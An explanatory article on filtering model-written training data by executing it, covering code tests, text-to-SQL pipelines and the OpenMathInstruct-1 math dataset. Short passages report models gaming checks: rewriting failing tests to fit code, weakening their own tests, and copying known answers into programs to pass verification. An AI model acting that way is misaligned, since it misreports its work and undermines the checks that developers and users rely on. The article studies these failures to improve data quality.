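# Filtering Synthetic Training Data by Running It: What Execution Checks Catch, Miss and Distort

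## What execution filtering is and how it can err

Execution filtering is a way to remove wrong examples from training data written by a language model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to follow requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of a request and a good response. Writing these pairs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have models write them instead. Some of the answers in this synthetic instruction-tuning data are wrong. When an answer is a program, a database query or a call to an online service (an API call), developers can easily look for errors by running it and keeping the pair only if the result passes a check. But the check is sometimes wrong, and the examples that pass tend to be easier than the original set.

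### Where the wrong answers come from

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, built an early set of this kind. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed OpenAI's GPT-3 model eight tasks at a time as examples, and had it write new tasks, followed by inputs and outputs for them. They ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances. Their filters were rules of thumb about the text, and none involved running the outputs. They dropped instructions that overlapped too much in wording with earlier ones or were very long or very short, and outputs that merely repeated their input. One of the team then read 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable.

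The teacher model writes the data, and the student model trains on it. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was both. Datasets differ in how much of each example the teacher writes. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) uses 453,889 requests written by people, with responses written by a model. In the training set of *X-Coder* (2026), the programming tasks, solutions and tests are all synthetic. The more of an example the teacher writes, the less independent material there is to check it against.

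A label is the part of an example that training treats as the correct output, such as a number, a program, an API call or the expected result of a test. A hallucinated label is a plausible but wrong label that the model made up. Suppose a teacher model writes this problem: "A school buys 17 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils to each of 22 pupils. How many pencils are left?" The model also writes a program, `print(17*12 - 22*9)`, and gives 16 as the answer. The program prints 6. The model probably calculated 22 × 9 as 188 instead of 198. Nothing in the wording reveals the error, and a student model trained on the stated answer would be trained on a wrong label.

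### The filter, step by step

The teacher generates a response. A script extracts the program or call from the surrounding text and runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where bad code can do no damage. The script then compares the result with an expected one, and keeps or drops the example. With x for the request, p for the program and a for the expected result, the rule is:

keep (x, p) if and only if run(p) = a

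In the pencil example, run(p) is 6 and a is 16, so the filter drops the pair. Dropping it is correct because the label is wrong, but this also discards a correct program.

Both halves of that equation are more complicated than they look. The result of run(p) depends on the sandbox and the time limit as well as the program. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) removes the program's administrator rights, makes a directory read-only and monitors memory, running time and requests to the operating system. In one comparison, the share of solutions that passed was 1.4% higher than in Firejail, a commonly used sandbox, so the choice of sandbox can slightly change the pass rate. A correct program also fails if it exceeds the time limit.

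Meta's Llama 3 team used a filter like this to produce about a million training exchanges. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse, so the team used execution as an outside source of truth. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random code snippets, then solved them. A parser and a linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes without running it) checked each solution. The model also wrote unit tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and the team ran them with the solution in a container. When a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Only exchanges that passed every check went into the training set. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and right after correction.

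Other builders generate new attempts instead of repairing failed ones, which is called rejection sampling. The pipeline in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) generates three solutions per problem, each with its own tests, keeps the first one that passes, and drops the problem if none does.

### Four checks of rising strength

How reliable a pass is depends mostly on where the expected result comes from. The pencil problem shows which errors can still get through at each level.

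| Check | What a pass establishes | A wrong example that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs without error | It is valid code that finishes | `print(17*12 - 9)`, which prints 195 |
| Its result equals the label the model wrote beside it | Program and label agree | The same program, beside the stated answer 195 |
| Its result equals a reference answer | The result is right for this input | `print(17*12 % 22)`, the remainder when 22 divides 204, which happens to be 6 |
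| It passes tests on many inputs | The results are right for the inputs tried | A function that returns a negative number when the pencils run out, if no test covers that case |

Checking only that a program runs without error requires no expected result, and it still removes many samples. *ExecVerify* (2026) ran 239,992 synthetic program-and-input pairs and discarded those that crashed, ran too long or printed too much, which left 201,537. In *PrivCode++* (2026), the same kind of filter removed 34.38% of the generated samples. A second model then described each surviving program in words, and comparing that description with the original request removed another 5.91%. These programs ran but, as far as a model could judge, did not do what was requested.

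*From Words to Code* (Khatry, Deep and colleagues, 2023) describes a help-forum user who wanted to cut the last character off every entry in a column. The top-ranked program called a function with one argument where it needs two, so it raised an error and the check removed it. Two other candidates ran without errors but returned only the last character of each entry. *MuninAI* (2026) presents a framework of AI agents for research groups that marks each piece of code as executed, compiled or linted. The paper warns that even "executed" does not show that the result is correct.

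**Agreeing with the model's own label.** The second check compares a program's output with either an answer stated by the same model or the expected outputs in tests that model wrote. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) calls the version with tests self-validation and cites three projects that use it. A pass shows only that the model's outputs agree with each other. If the model misread the pencil problem and took the school to hand out 9 pencils in total, the program and the stated answer may well contain the same mistake. The model can also produce agreement after a test fails. In the Llama 3 pipeline, a model whose code failed a test could either fix the code or change the test to fit the code. MuninAI's designers expected an agent to weaken its own tests, so they took tests from the specification or from a separate generation step.

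Passing tests written by the same model is still some evidence that a program is correct, because a model that makes a random slip in one will often not repeat it in the other. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) supports this with an experiment. In a random selection of responses, only 24.1% passed the tests that the model had written for them. Models were then trained on 15,600 examples each and tested on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems. The model trained on passing responses solved 65.2% of the problems in a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 61.6% for a random selection and 57.9% for failing responses. Some of the failing responses were presumably correct programs with faulty tests, but this check provides no way to identify them.

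An execution filter can compare a response's result with a reference answer, which is known independently of the response. For *Beacon* (2026), a project on reasoning about images, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote solutions that used code, and the builders kept only those whose final answer matched the known one. Where no answer key exists, builders can sometimes make one. *Semi-Instruct* (2024) runs code already known to be correct to get the expected outputs, so no model has to predict them.

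A match rules out both of the pencil mistakes so far, 16 and 195. It does not rule out a spurious program, one that gives the right result on the input tried without doing what the request asked, like the remainder trick in the table. The reference can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checks, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in the original HumanEval benchmark had errors. The comparison can fail too. A checker that compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and in one audit the review cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Much of this trouble comes from extracting an answer from prose. Using a program's output partly avoids that, but differences in rounding and formatting can still cause correct answers to be rejected.

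**Passing tests on many inputs.** A test that changes the number of pencils per pupil catches the remainder trick. With 8 each, 28 pencils are left over, but the trick still gives 6. The builder must also choose a threshold τ, the fraction of tests a solution must pass, where τ = 1 means all of them. Passing is weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the tests cover few cases, as they often do. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests.

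Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked passing fixes for SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports in which hidden tests decide whether an AI's fix is accepted. They counted a fix as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and running a script exposed the fault. By that cautious standard, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing fixes were wrong. Builders can measure a test set's errors directly by running the tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong, as *CodeContests-O* (2026) does, but most builders of synthetic data don't have such solutions.

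### A thousand problems

A hypothetical example shows how these errors affect a dataset. A teacher model answers 1,000 problems once each, half of them easy and half hard. It gets 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones right. The filter keeps 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
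| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Correct answers that survive (95%) | 380 | 95 | 475 |
| Wrong answers that survive (10%) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total that survives | 390 | 135 | 525 |
| Wrong share of what survives | 2.6% | 29.6% | 9.5% |

The 50 wrong answers that pass the filter are **false accepts**. The 25 correct answers it rejects, 20 easy and 5 hard, are **false rejects**. (Most papers call these false positives and false negatives, but usage varies.) **Precision** is the share of kept examples that are correct, here 475 out of 525, or 90.5%, up from 50% before the filter. **Yield** is the share of generated examples that are kept, here 52.5%. **Coverage** is the share of problems, tools or task types that still have at least one example. With one answer per problem, overall coverage equals yield, but coverage is 78% for easy problems and 27% for hard ones.

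On precision alone this looks like a good filter. Yet hard problems have gone from 50% of the data to 25.7%, and about 30% of the hard examples that remain are wrong. Both effects come from the same place. The filter keeps a correct answer 9.5 times as readily as a wrong one (95% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9.5, whatever they were before. On easy problems those odds start at 4 to 1 and end at 38 to 1. On hard problems they start at 1 to 4 and end at about 2.4 to 1. In general, if the teacher is right with probability q, and the filter keeps correct answers at rate α and wrong ones at rate β, then

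precision = qα / (qα + (1 − q)β)

and a small q drags precision down however good the filter looks on average. For the hard problems to reach 90.5%, the filter would have to let through 2.5% of wrong answers, a quarter of the assumed rate.

Rejection sampling fixes part of this. The teacher answers each problem up to four times, and the filter keeps the first answer that passes. If the attempts are independent, coverage of the hard problems rises from 27% to 72%, and they make up 42% of the kept data. But each hard example that passes is as likely to be wrong as before, and there are now more of them, so overall precision drops from 90.5% to about 86%. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to keep misunderstanding it, and some problems never yield a pass. In the pipeline of *SKT* (2026), a method for training models to use written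 instructions called skills, a task that runs out of attempts produces no training example for that teacher.

The example also assumes that the filter errs at the same rate on easy and hard problems, which real checks may not do. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model that judged answers without a reference wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With those rates in place of the flat 5%, 51 correct hard answers survive alongside the same 40 wrong ones, so 44% of the surviving hard examples are wrong and the hard share of the data falls to 18%. Running code may behave better than a language model judge, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real tests. Among the SWE-Gym tasks that their starting model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.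 So some problems that look hard in a filter's records are ordinary problems with a bad test.

The strictness of a filter therefore affects more than accuracy. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this mathematically in a simplified setting, where one threshold determines how accurate the accepted examples must be, and therefore how many there are and which kinds of problem they come from. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLoop*, warn that filtering alone tends to discard difficult samples and can bias data about software tools towards short requests and simple tools. They send the error back to the model and let it try up to three times to repair the example. The ExecVerify team shifted its data towards harder examples by also dropping, after its execution check, every example that its model could already solve more than three times out of ten.

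### What running cannot check

Much instruction data contains nothing for a filter to run, such as the request for an essay about school safety that Wang and colleagues use as an example. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) write in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* that a test on code usually gives a definite pass or fail, whereas correctness in prose can be fuzzy. Even some coding requests call for answers that don't run by themselves. The Llama 3 team found people asking for pseudo-code, or for an edit to a few lines of a larger program. Running code also doesn't show whether it is readable or its comments help. To judge these qualities, the team had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each response for correctness and style, and kept only those with perfect scores. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because this rule removed the most challenging prompts, so the team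 had to get the hardest responses revised until they passed.

Intent is harder, because it can be missing even when the code runs and has tests. About half of the faulty tests Zhang and colleagues found demanded behaviour that the bug report never asked for. Others depended on an exact string, or on an interface that the report did not specify. One test relied on a private method the report never mentioned, so an AI could write a correct fix and still fail. The researchers repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the request, and the starting model then solved them an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. In one case, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

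Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, avoided the problem by writing requests as programs, which they called puzzles, instead of in English. A puzzle is a function f, and a solution is a function g such that f(g(x), x) = True for the input x. One puzzle, for example, is to find a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added. Because the puzzle itself checks the solution, there is no label to hallucinate and no unstated intent. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex model write puzzles and up to 128 attempted solutions for each, and kept solutions that passed within one second. A small model trained on a million checked pairs solved 38.2% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts, compared with 21.5% after training on a million unchecked pairs and 7.5% with no such training. The drawback is that few people who want help from a computer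 would write their request as a function.

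## Database queries that return the right rows for the wrong reason

Text-to-SQL models translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and developers train them on pairs of a question and a query. Running the queries is an easy way to filter these pairs, but a wrong query can return the right rows by coincidence. Researchers encountered this problem years before they used language models to write training data.

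### Spurious programs

Semantic parsing is the task of turning a sentence into a program. Only experts can write the programs for training examples, so many researchers turned to a cheaper kind of example, which gives the sentence and the answer but no program. The training algorithm searches for programs that produce the answer and trains on the ones it finds, and some of these are spurious. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, give an example based on a table of Olympic medals. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals, and the answer is 5. One program counts the rows with more than ten silvers. Another looks up Japan's rank in the table, which also happens to be 5. (Flawed reasoning in mathematics can likewise end at the right number.)

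Wrong programs are most likely to give the right answer by chance when there are few possible answers. In the Natural Language for Visual Reasoning (NLVR) dataset, each sentence describes an image of coloured shapes in boxes, and the answer is either true or false. A program that answers at random is right half the time. But NLVR pairs each sentence with four images. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts a program as correct only if it gives the right answer for all four. Random answers would pass that test with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.

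Under the four-image rule, a search that proposes 160 unrelated programs would still keep about ten by luck, and wrong programs that resemble the right one pass much more often. For example, "exactly two" and "at least two" differ only on images with three or more. Goldman and colleagues found that training with this rule alone failed, both because of spurious programs and because the search had too many possible programs to get through. They then pooled evidence across sentences by replacing words like "yellow" and "square" with categories like colour and shape, so that many sentences shared a pattern, and favouring programs that gave right answers across a whole pattern. They also wrote programs by hand for 106 of the patterns. Accuracy reached 82.5%, 14.7 percentage points above the best earlier result.

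Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, also compared related sentences. "There are two boxes with three yellow squares" and "There are three yellow squares" share a phrase, so the correct programs should handle that phrase in the same way. The researchers gave a program extra reward during training if it did. They also redesigned the programming language, because in the old one the same phrase needed different code in different sentences. On NLVR's public test set, the new language raised the share of sentences the model got right on all four images from 61.3% to 69.6%, and adding the reward raised it to 71.0%.

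Lee, Kim and Jung instead ran the programs on more inputs. Every program in their pool had already given the right answers for its own four images, and they ran each one on about 80 more, taken from the 20 training sentences with the most similar wording. No one had labelled these images for the sentence in question, so they used the programs' majority answer as the label. They dropped programs that agreed with the majority on less than a threshold share τ of the images.

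They then checked the programs for 30 sentences by hand. With τ = 0.8, 99.5% of the dropped programs were spurious, but 60% of the spurious programs survived. With τ = 1, only 18% of the spurious programs survived, and the filter dropped correct programs just as rarely. Yet the model trained with τ = 0.8 did better. The researchers suspect that a strict vote drops too many correct programs early in training, which limits what the search can find later. With τ = 0.8, the filter raised the share of test sentences with four right answers from 74.0% to 75.2%. On a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

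In one of their failures, the sentence was "There are 2 black blocks". The program for "at least two black blocks" scored 1.0 in the vote, while the correct program, for "exactly two", scored 0.62. A third program, which only checked whether there was any object in a box, also scored 1.0. Two programs with perfect scores must have agreed on every image, so every image must have contained at least two black blocks. Extra inputs expose a spurious program only if it gives a different answer on some of them.

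### One extra row

Suppose a shop's database has a table of customers and a table of orders. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only customers, and each has ordered once. The question is "How many customers placed an order?" The table below shows three queries and what they return as the data changes.

| Query | One order each | Then Ana orders again | Then Dev registers but orders nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
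| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers` | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders` | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last query answers the question, because `DISTINCT` counts each customer once. On the original data, a filter that checked for the correct answer, 3, would keep all three queries. Ana's second order exposes the query that counts orders, but only a customer like Dev exposes the one that counts customers. A majority vote would also fail, because after Ana's second order and Dev's registration the two wrong queries both return 4, and the vote would reject the correct one.

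### What recent pipelines run

Synthetic text-to-SQL data usually comes without a known answer. In most of the recent pipelines described here, the teacher writes a query for an existing database and then a question to go with it. The query therefore defines the answer, and the main risk is that the question doesn't match it. If the teacher pairs a query that counts orders with a question about customers, running the query shows only that it works, and adding rows to the database won't reveal the mismatch because there is no second result to compare.

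In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2027) started from 3,000 human-written examples from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large and messy databases, and looked for kinds of query that these examples lacked. They took the skeleton of each missing kind, meaning the query's structure with the names and values blanked out. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family then wrote a query with that skeleton for one of BIRD's databases. The pipeline kept the query only if it parsed, ran, returned at least one row and still had the intended skeleton. The same model then wrote a question for the query and, in a separate step, judged whether the two matched.

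Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, used a similar sequence at Amazon to build training data for advertising analysis. Their examples are programs that call the company's internal services, each with a plan in words. They filter the examples through three checks, which they call gates. Gate 1 removes code that crashes, takes too long or makes a failed API call. Gate 2 removes code whose output is empty or lacks a requested figure. In gate 3, several language models judge whether the request, the plan and the code agree. The mechanical checks take less compute and run first, so the judges read only code that produced a full result. Gate 1 removed 42,100 examples, gate 2 removed 20,500 and gate 3 removed 22,300, leaving 15,100.

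| Left out of every 100 generated | COAL-SQL | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| After running the code | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| After checking for missing output | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| After checking the skeleton | 22.6 | (no such check) |
| After a model compared the request with the code | about 19 | 15.1 |

In both pipelines, failing to run was the most common reason for rejection. But in CRAFT the judges also rejected 60% of the programs that ran and produced a full result, compared with about 15% in COAL-SQL. The order of writing probably explains some of this difference. COAL-SQL's teacher only has to describe a finished query, whereas CRAFT's teacher has to get from a request to a plan and then to code, with more chances to go wrong. Neither paper gives an error rate for its judges. Another model graded 200 of COAL-SQL's accepted examples and rated them as good as or better than BIRD's human-written ones,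 but this is still one model's assessment of another's work.

*Text2SQL-Flow* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pipeline from the same group, filters its new queries with SQL's `EXPLAIN` command, which makes the database plan a query without running it. The command fails if the query has a syntax error or refers to a column that doesn't exist. The group avoids running queries at this stage because that can favour fast ones, for example when a busy machine pushes a slow query past its time limit. But queries that would never finish, or would return nothing, can pass this check. The pipeline runs the queries only later, when it adds reasoning to the examples.

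### Checking the question against the query

All of these pipelines therefore also use a model to compare the question with the query. *SemanticAgent* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a query that computes `AVG(CDSCode)` on a database of Californian schools. The query runs and returns a number, but the average is meaningless because CDSCode is a school's identification code.

In their pipeline, a model first writes notes on each database, covering what each column means, which operations make sense for it and how the tables connect. Another step checks every new query against these notes and repairs the errors it finds. The full dataset took about 2,880 hours of GPU time, and checking and repair accounted for 74.3% of that.

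The researchers compared their data with data from OmniSQL, an earlier method, on databases from Spider 2.0, a benchmark modelled on large companies' complex databases. The results were mixed. The table gives the share of queries that ran and, among those, the share that a model judged to match their questions.

| | Queries that ran | Of those, judged to match | Matching pairs per 100 generated |
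|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL | 35.3% | 90.4% | 32 |
| SemanticAgent | 63.1% | 72.2% | 46 |

SemanticAgent produced more usable pairs per attempt than OmniSQL, but 28% of its pairs that ran were wrong, compared with 10% of OmniSQL's. Gao and colleagues argue that OmniSQL's match rate may be inflated, because the few queries that ran may have been mostly simple. This doesn't explain the results on BIRD, where more than 90% of each method's queries ran and SemanticAgent still had the lower match rate, 91.3% compared with 97.4%. Even so, a small model trained on SemanticAgent's data answered 62.4% of BIRD's development questions correctly, compared with 59.8% for the same model trained on OmniSQL's, possibly because varied and complex queries matter more than a few extra mismatches. The match rate may also be a poor measure, since the model that judged the pairs had also written SemanticAgent's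 data.

Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, measured how reliable such checks are. They labelled 181 synthetic pairs by hand and tried four filters on them. Their own is a small alignment model, which they trained to score how well a question fits a query. Its training data was more than 9,000 examples based on BIRD, half of them deliberately corrupted. The second filter is a language model judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B. The other two give a model three tries to write the query again from the question, and drop the pair if it can't. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

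| Filter | Good pairs kept (of 153) | Bad pairs kept (of 28) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 84.5% |
| Alignment model | 142 | 8 | 94.7% |
| Language model judge | 146 | 20 | 88.0% |
| Rewriting by a large model | 15 | 2 | 88.2% |
| Rewriting by a small fine-tuned model | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The alignment model removed 20 of the 28 bad pairs (71%, which the paper calls specificity), while the judge removed only 8 (29%). The paper reports that the alignment model reduced the share of bad pairs from 16% to 4%, but these counts give about 5%. The thousand-problem example in the previous section assumed a filter that was 9.5 times as likely to keep a correct example as a wrong one. The ratio here is 3.2 for the alignment model and 1.3 for the judge. At the judge's ratio, a dataset in which 70% of the pairs are right would improve only to about 76%.

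With so few bad pairs, these figures are rough, and the alignment model's true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The paper also reports each filter at its best threshold, which overstates how well they all perform, and a newer judge than Llama 3 might do better. The finding about rewriting is clearer, because both versions dropped more than 90% of the good pairs and the large model's version barely improved precision. Models most easily reproduce simple queries, so such a filter would probably also leave the data simpler.

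Some questions have more than one right query. FALCON gives the example "Which states use black and white as their license plate colors?", which could mean plates with both colours or plates with either. A filter that expects a single correct query will treat one of these readings as an error. FALCON tries to detect ambiguous questions and store a second query with them. In a check of 100 finished examples, this worked for only two of the seven that needed a second query.

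### Must a query return rows?

COAL-SQL and CRAFT both drop queries that return nothing, because empty results often indicate a mistake. A query may look for "owner" in a column that contains "OWNER", or join two tables on the wrong columns. FALCON describes a model that was asked for flights that took off from Florida and New York, and wrote a condition requiring a single flight to have departed from both. That query returns nothing on any database, so the rule would always catch it.

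But sometimes "none" is the correct answer. In the shop database, it is the answer to "Which customers have never placed an order?" until Dev registers. Companies often ask such questions hoping for an empty result, for example to check that no invoice went out twice.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) provides a way to estimate how many good queries the rule removes. It reports the results of running the human-written queries of two benchmarks on the benchmarks' own databases. For BIRD, 99.87% returned rows, so the rule would have removed only 2 of 1,534 queries. For Spider, an older benchmark with simpler databases, 92.55% returned rows, and the rule would have removed 77 of 1,034. Some of these queries return nothing because the answer is "none", and others because missing values or stray spaces in the data prevent a match. Either way, the rule would remove a correct example. The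 figure for BIRD may be so high because its annotators avoided questions with empty answers, in which case it is a poor guide to the questions that people really ask.

The rule is also inconsistent. In SQL, a query that counts rows returns a row even if the count is 0. If every customer has placed an order, "Which customers have never placed an order?" fails the check, while "How many customers have never placed an order?" passes with the answer 0. A meaningless count over no rows also passes, unless the builder treats zero as empty.

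The rule also removes complicated queries more often, especially on small databases. Each added condition, such as a date range or a minimum price, can only reduce the number of matching rows, so queries with many conditions are more likely to return none. An experiment in COAL-SQL suggests that such gaps in training data matter. It compared models trained on two sets of 3,000 BIRD examples, one random and one without aggregation queries, which compute things like counts and averages. The model trained without aggregation queries did worse overall, with the largest drop on questions that needed them. A model that never sees a question with an empty answer may have similar trouble with those questions.

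### Databases that separate similar queries

If a query returns nothing, a builder could add rows to the database that make it return something, instead of discarding the query. Well-chosen rows can also expose wrong queries, as Ana's second order did. Several older tools generate such rows automatically, but only from a query already known to be correct. They make small changes to that query and build a database on which the original and the changed versions give different results.

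Habibollah and Rafiei instead had a language model build the database from the question and the table definitions. The model picks the tables and columns that the question seems to need, then fills them with rows, including values that might expose a misreading. For the question about customers, these would ideally include someone who ordered twice and someone who never ordered. A model then scores the database from 1 to 10 for qualities such as variety and whether the links between tables are intact. If the average is below 8, it sends back comments for another attempt, up to three times.

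They used these databases to test ten text-to-SQL systems. Normally a system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's database. Here it also had to match on the new database. With databases built by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the accuracy of five systems on BIRD fell by 6.3 to 9.1 percentage points, which means that 9% to 13% of the queries that had passed on the original database failed on the new one. On Spider, two systems swapped places in the ranking. The largest drop was on Spider 2.0, where the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 40% to 26% with databases built by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

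A second test can only lower a score, so these drops are evidence of wrong queries only if the new databases are valid. If a database gave two customers the same ID, for example, two correct queries might return different results. According to the paper, about 99% of the databases were free of such faults. A more common problem is that some databases lack the data needed to test a query. For 18% of the BIRD questions, the reference query returned no rows on the new database, so a wrong query that also returned no rows would still match.

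In 40 of the 84 such cases the researchers examined, the model had left out a table or column that the reference query used. In 27, it had used values that differed from those in the reference query, such as "Prague 1" for "Prague". In the other 17, BIRD's question was ambiguous or didn't fit its query. So checks on these databases probably miss some wrong queries too.

SynSQL is a tool for testing models, and none of the pipelines above uses anything like it to filter training data. COAL-SQL and Text2SQL-Flow could do so when they add step-by-step reasoning to their training examples. In both, the teacher sees the stored query and writes reasoning that ends in its own query. Both keep the reasoning only if the two queries return the same result on the given database. If every customer in that database has ordered exactly once, reasoning that ends by counting orders instead of customers will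 pass. Because there are two queries to compare, adding a single repeat order to the database would be enough to catch the mistake.

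## OpenMathInstruct-1: code solutions checked against a known answer

Mathematics benchmarks contain thousands of problems with known answers, so a dataset builder who starts from them never has to trust model-written labels. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) built *OpenMathInstruct-1* this way at NVIDIA. They had a model write new solutions to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set from school competitions. They kept the solutions whose final answers matched the reference answers.

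The teacher was Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Most earlier datasets came from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, whose terms restrict how developers can use models trained on their output. Mixtral was much weaker at mathematics, solving 28.4% of MATH problems compared with 53.9% for GPT-4, and the team made up for this with a very large number of attempts.

### Writing and checking the solutions

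Each prompt contained an instruction, five solved examples and one training problem. Mixtral answered in a mix of English and Python. Whenever it finished a block of code, an interpreter ran it and added the output to the text, and Mixtral continued from there. One sample solution finds the price of a $120 lamp after a 20% discount. The code calculates the price, the interpreter returns 96.0, and the solution gives 96 dollars as the answer.

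The filter checks only the final answer, which the model has to put in a box. Running the code makes the arithmetic reliable, but the filter doesn't check the code's output, and about 35% of the kept MATH solutions contain no code at all. The boxed answer can also differ from what the code printed. When asked for the 100th decimal digit of 13/90, a model trained on this data wrote code that printed 4, which is correct, and then boxed 7. The filter would reject that solution, but it would keep one with wrong code and a correct boxed answer.

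In each attempt, the prompt and solution together could take up at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), with at most three blocks of code and 512 new tokens after each block. Generation stopped at the first error, so the dataset has no examples of a model recovering from a mistake in its code. This affected the trained models. On one geometry problem, a model's first block returned an empty result, and the model repeated nearly the same code until it reached its limit of six blocks.

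Mixtral made 896 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH problems and 256 at each of the 7,473 GSM8K problems, or about 8.6 million in total. After removing duplicates, OpenMathInstruct-1 kept 1.8 million solutions with correct answers. The yield was about 54% for GSM8K and 12% for MATH. It also released 6.6 million solutions with wrong answers separately, so that developers could use them to train models that check solutions.

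The team also cleaned up the solutions that passed. They removed those with more than one boxed answer or an unfinished block of code, and cut any text after the answer. For example, Mixtral correctly answered that Caroline can make 66 lassis from twelve mangoes if two mangoes make eleven, but then started fitting a parabola.

Some correct answers probably failed the check because of their format. The comparison has some tolerance, since one solution in the dataset ends in −0.0 where the answer is 0. But when the team ran its grading script on another group's published outputs, the scores were 2–3% lower than that group had reported. The team thinks the other group used extra rules to find answers that weren't in the expected format.

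### Coverage

For GSM8K, 128 attempts per problem covered 99.1% of the problems. For MATH, 224 attempts per problem covered only 80.1%, which left about 1,490 problems without a solution. Coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so more attempts of the same kind helped less and less. Even with 12 times as many attempts as GPT-4, Mixtral covered less of MATH. The team therefore tried different prompts.

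| Prompt | Attempts per MATH problem | MATH coverage | Attempts per GSM8K problem | GSM8K coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general examples | 224 | 80.1% | 128 | 99.1% |
| Five examples from the problem's own subject | 224 | 80.1% | – | – |
| General examples plus a masked solution | 224 | 85.9% | 128 | 99.9% |
| Subject examples plus a masked solution | 224 | 87.5% | – | – |
| All of these combined | 896 | 93.0% | 256 | 99.9% |

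Examples from the same subject did not raise coverage on their own, but they covered some different problems, so the first two prompts together reached 85.1% with 448 attempts. A masked solution, an outline of the known solution with the results removed, did slightly better with half as many attempts. The final dataset covers all but four GSM8K problems and all but 522 MATH problems, but it has far more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

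### When the model copied the answer

The masks were the team's second attempt at using known solutions. Both benchmarks provide a worked solution in English for every problem, and the team first put the whole text in the prompt so that, in theory, Mixtral would only have to translate it into code. Coverage rose considerably, but when the team read the results, they found that many solutions were shortcuts. Some were just `print(ANSWER)`, with the number from the worked solution in place of ANSWER. Others were a single sentence, "The answer is ANSWER". These always passed because a copied answer matches the reference, so the check works only if the model hasn't seen the answer.

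The team tried to filter out the shortcuts, but the model copied in too many different ways. In one problem, a couple's first child was born 15 years ago, the second a year later, the third on the second child's fourth birthday, and the fourth two years after that. The worked solution gives their ages as 15, 14, 10 and 8. Mixtral's program began with these ages already filled in, did some unnecessary calculations and gave the right answer. A rule against printing a bare number would miss this program, and a rule against using any number from the worked solution would be too strict, because 15 also appears in the question.

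So the team masked some of the numbers in the prompt instead. In one GSM8K problem, Lynne buys 7 books about cats, 2 books about the solar system and 3 magazines. Each book costs $7 and each magazine $4, and the question asks how much she spent. The masked solution keeps the numbers given in the question and replaces each calculated result with a letter.

| Step | Worked solution | Masked solution |
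|---|---|---|
| Number of books | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 + 2 = M |
| Cost of the books | 9 × 7 = 63 | M × 7 = N |
| Cost of the magazines | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = P |
| Total | 63 + 12 = 75 | N + P = Q |

A program that follows the masked version has to compute 9, 63, 12 and 75 itself. If it runs `print(Q)`, it crashes because Q has no value.

A model also wrote the masks, producing eight versions for each problem. The team dropped any that still contained the final answer or had a very different length, then preferred those with the fewest numbers. These steps guarantee only that the final answer is gone, so a few masks may still have contained intermediate results that Mixtral could copy.

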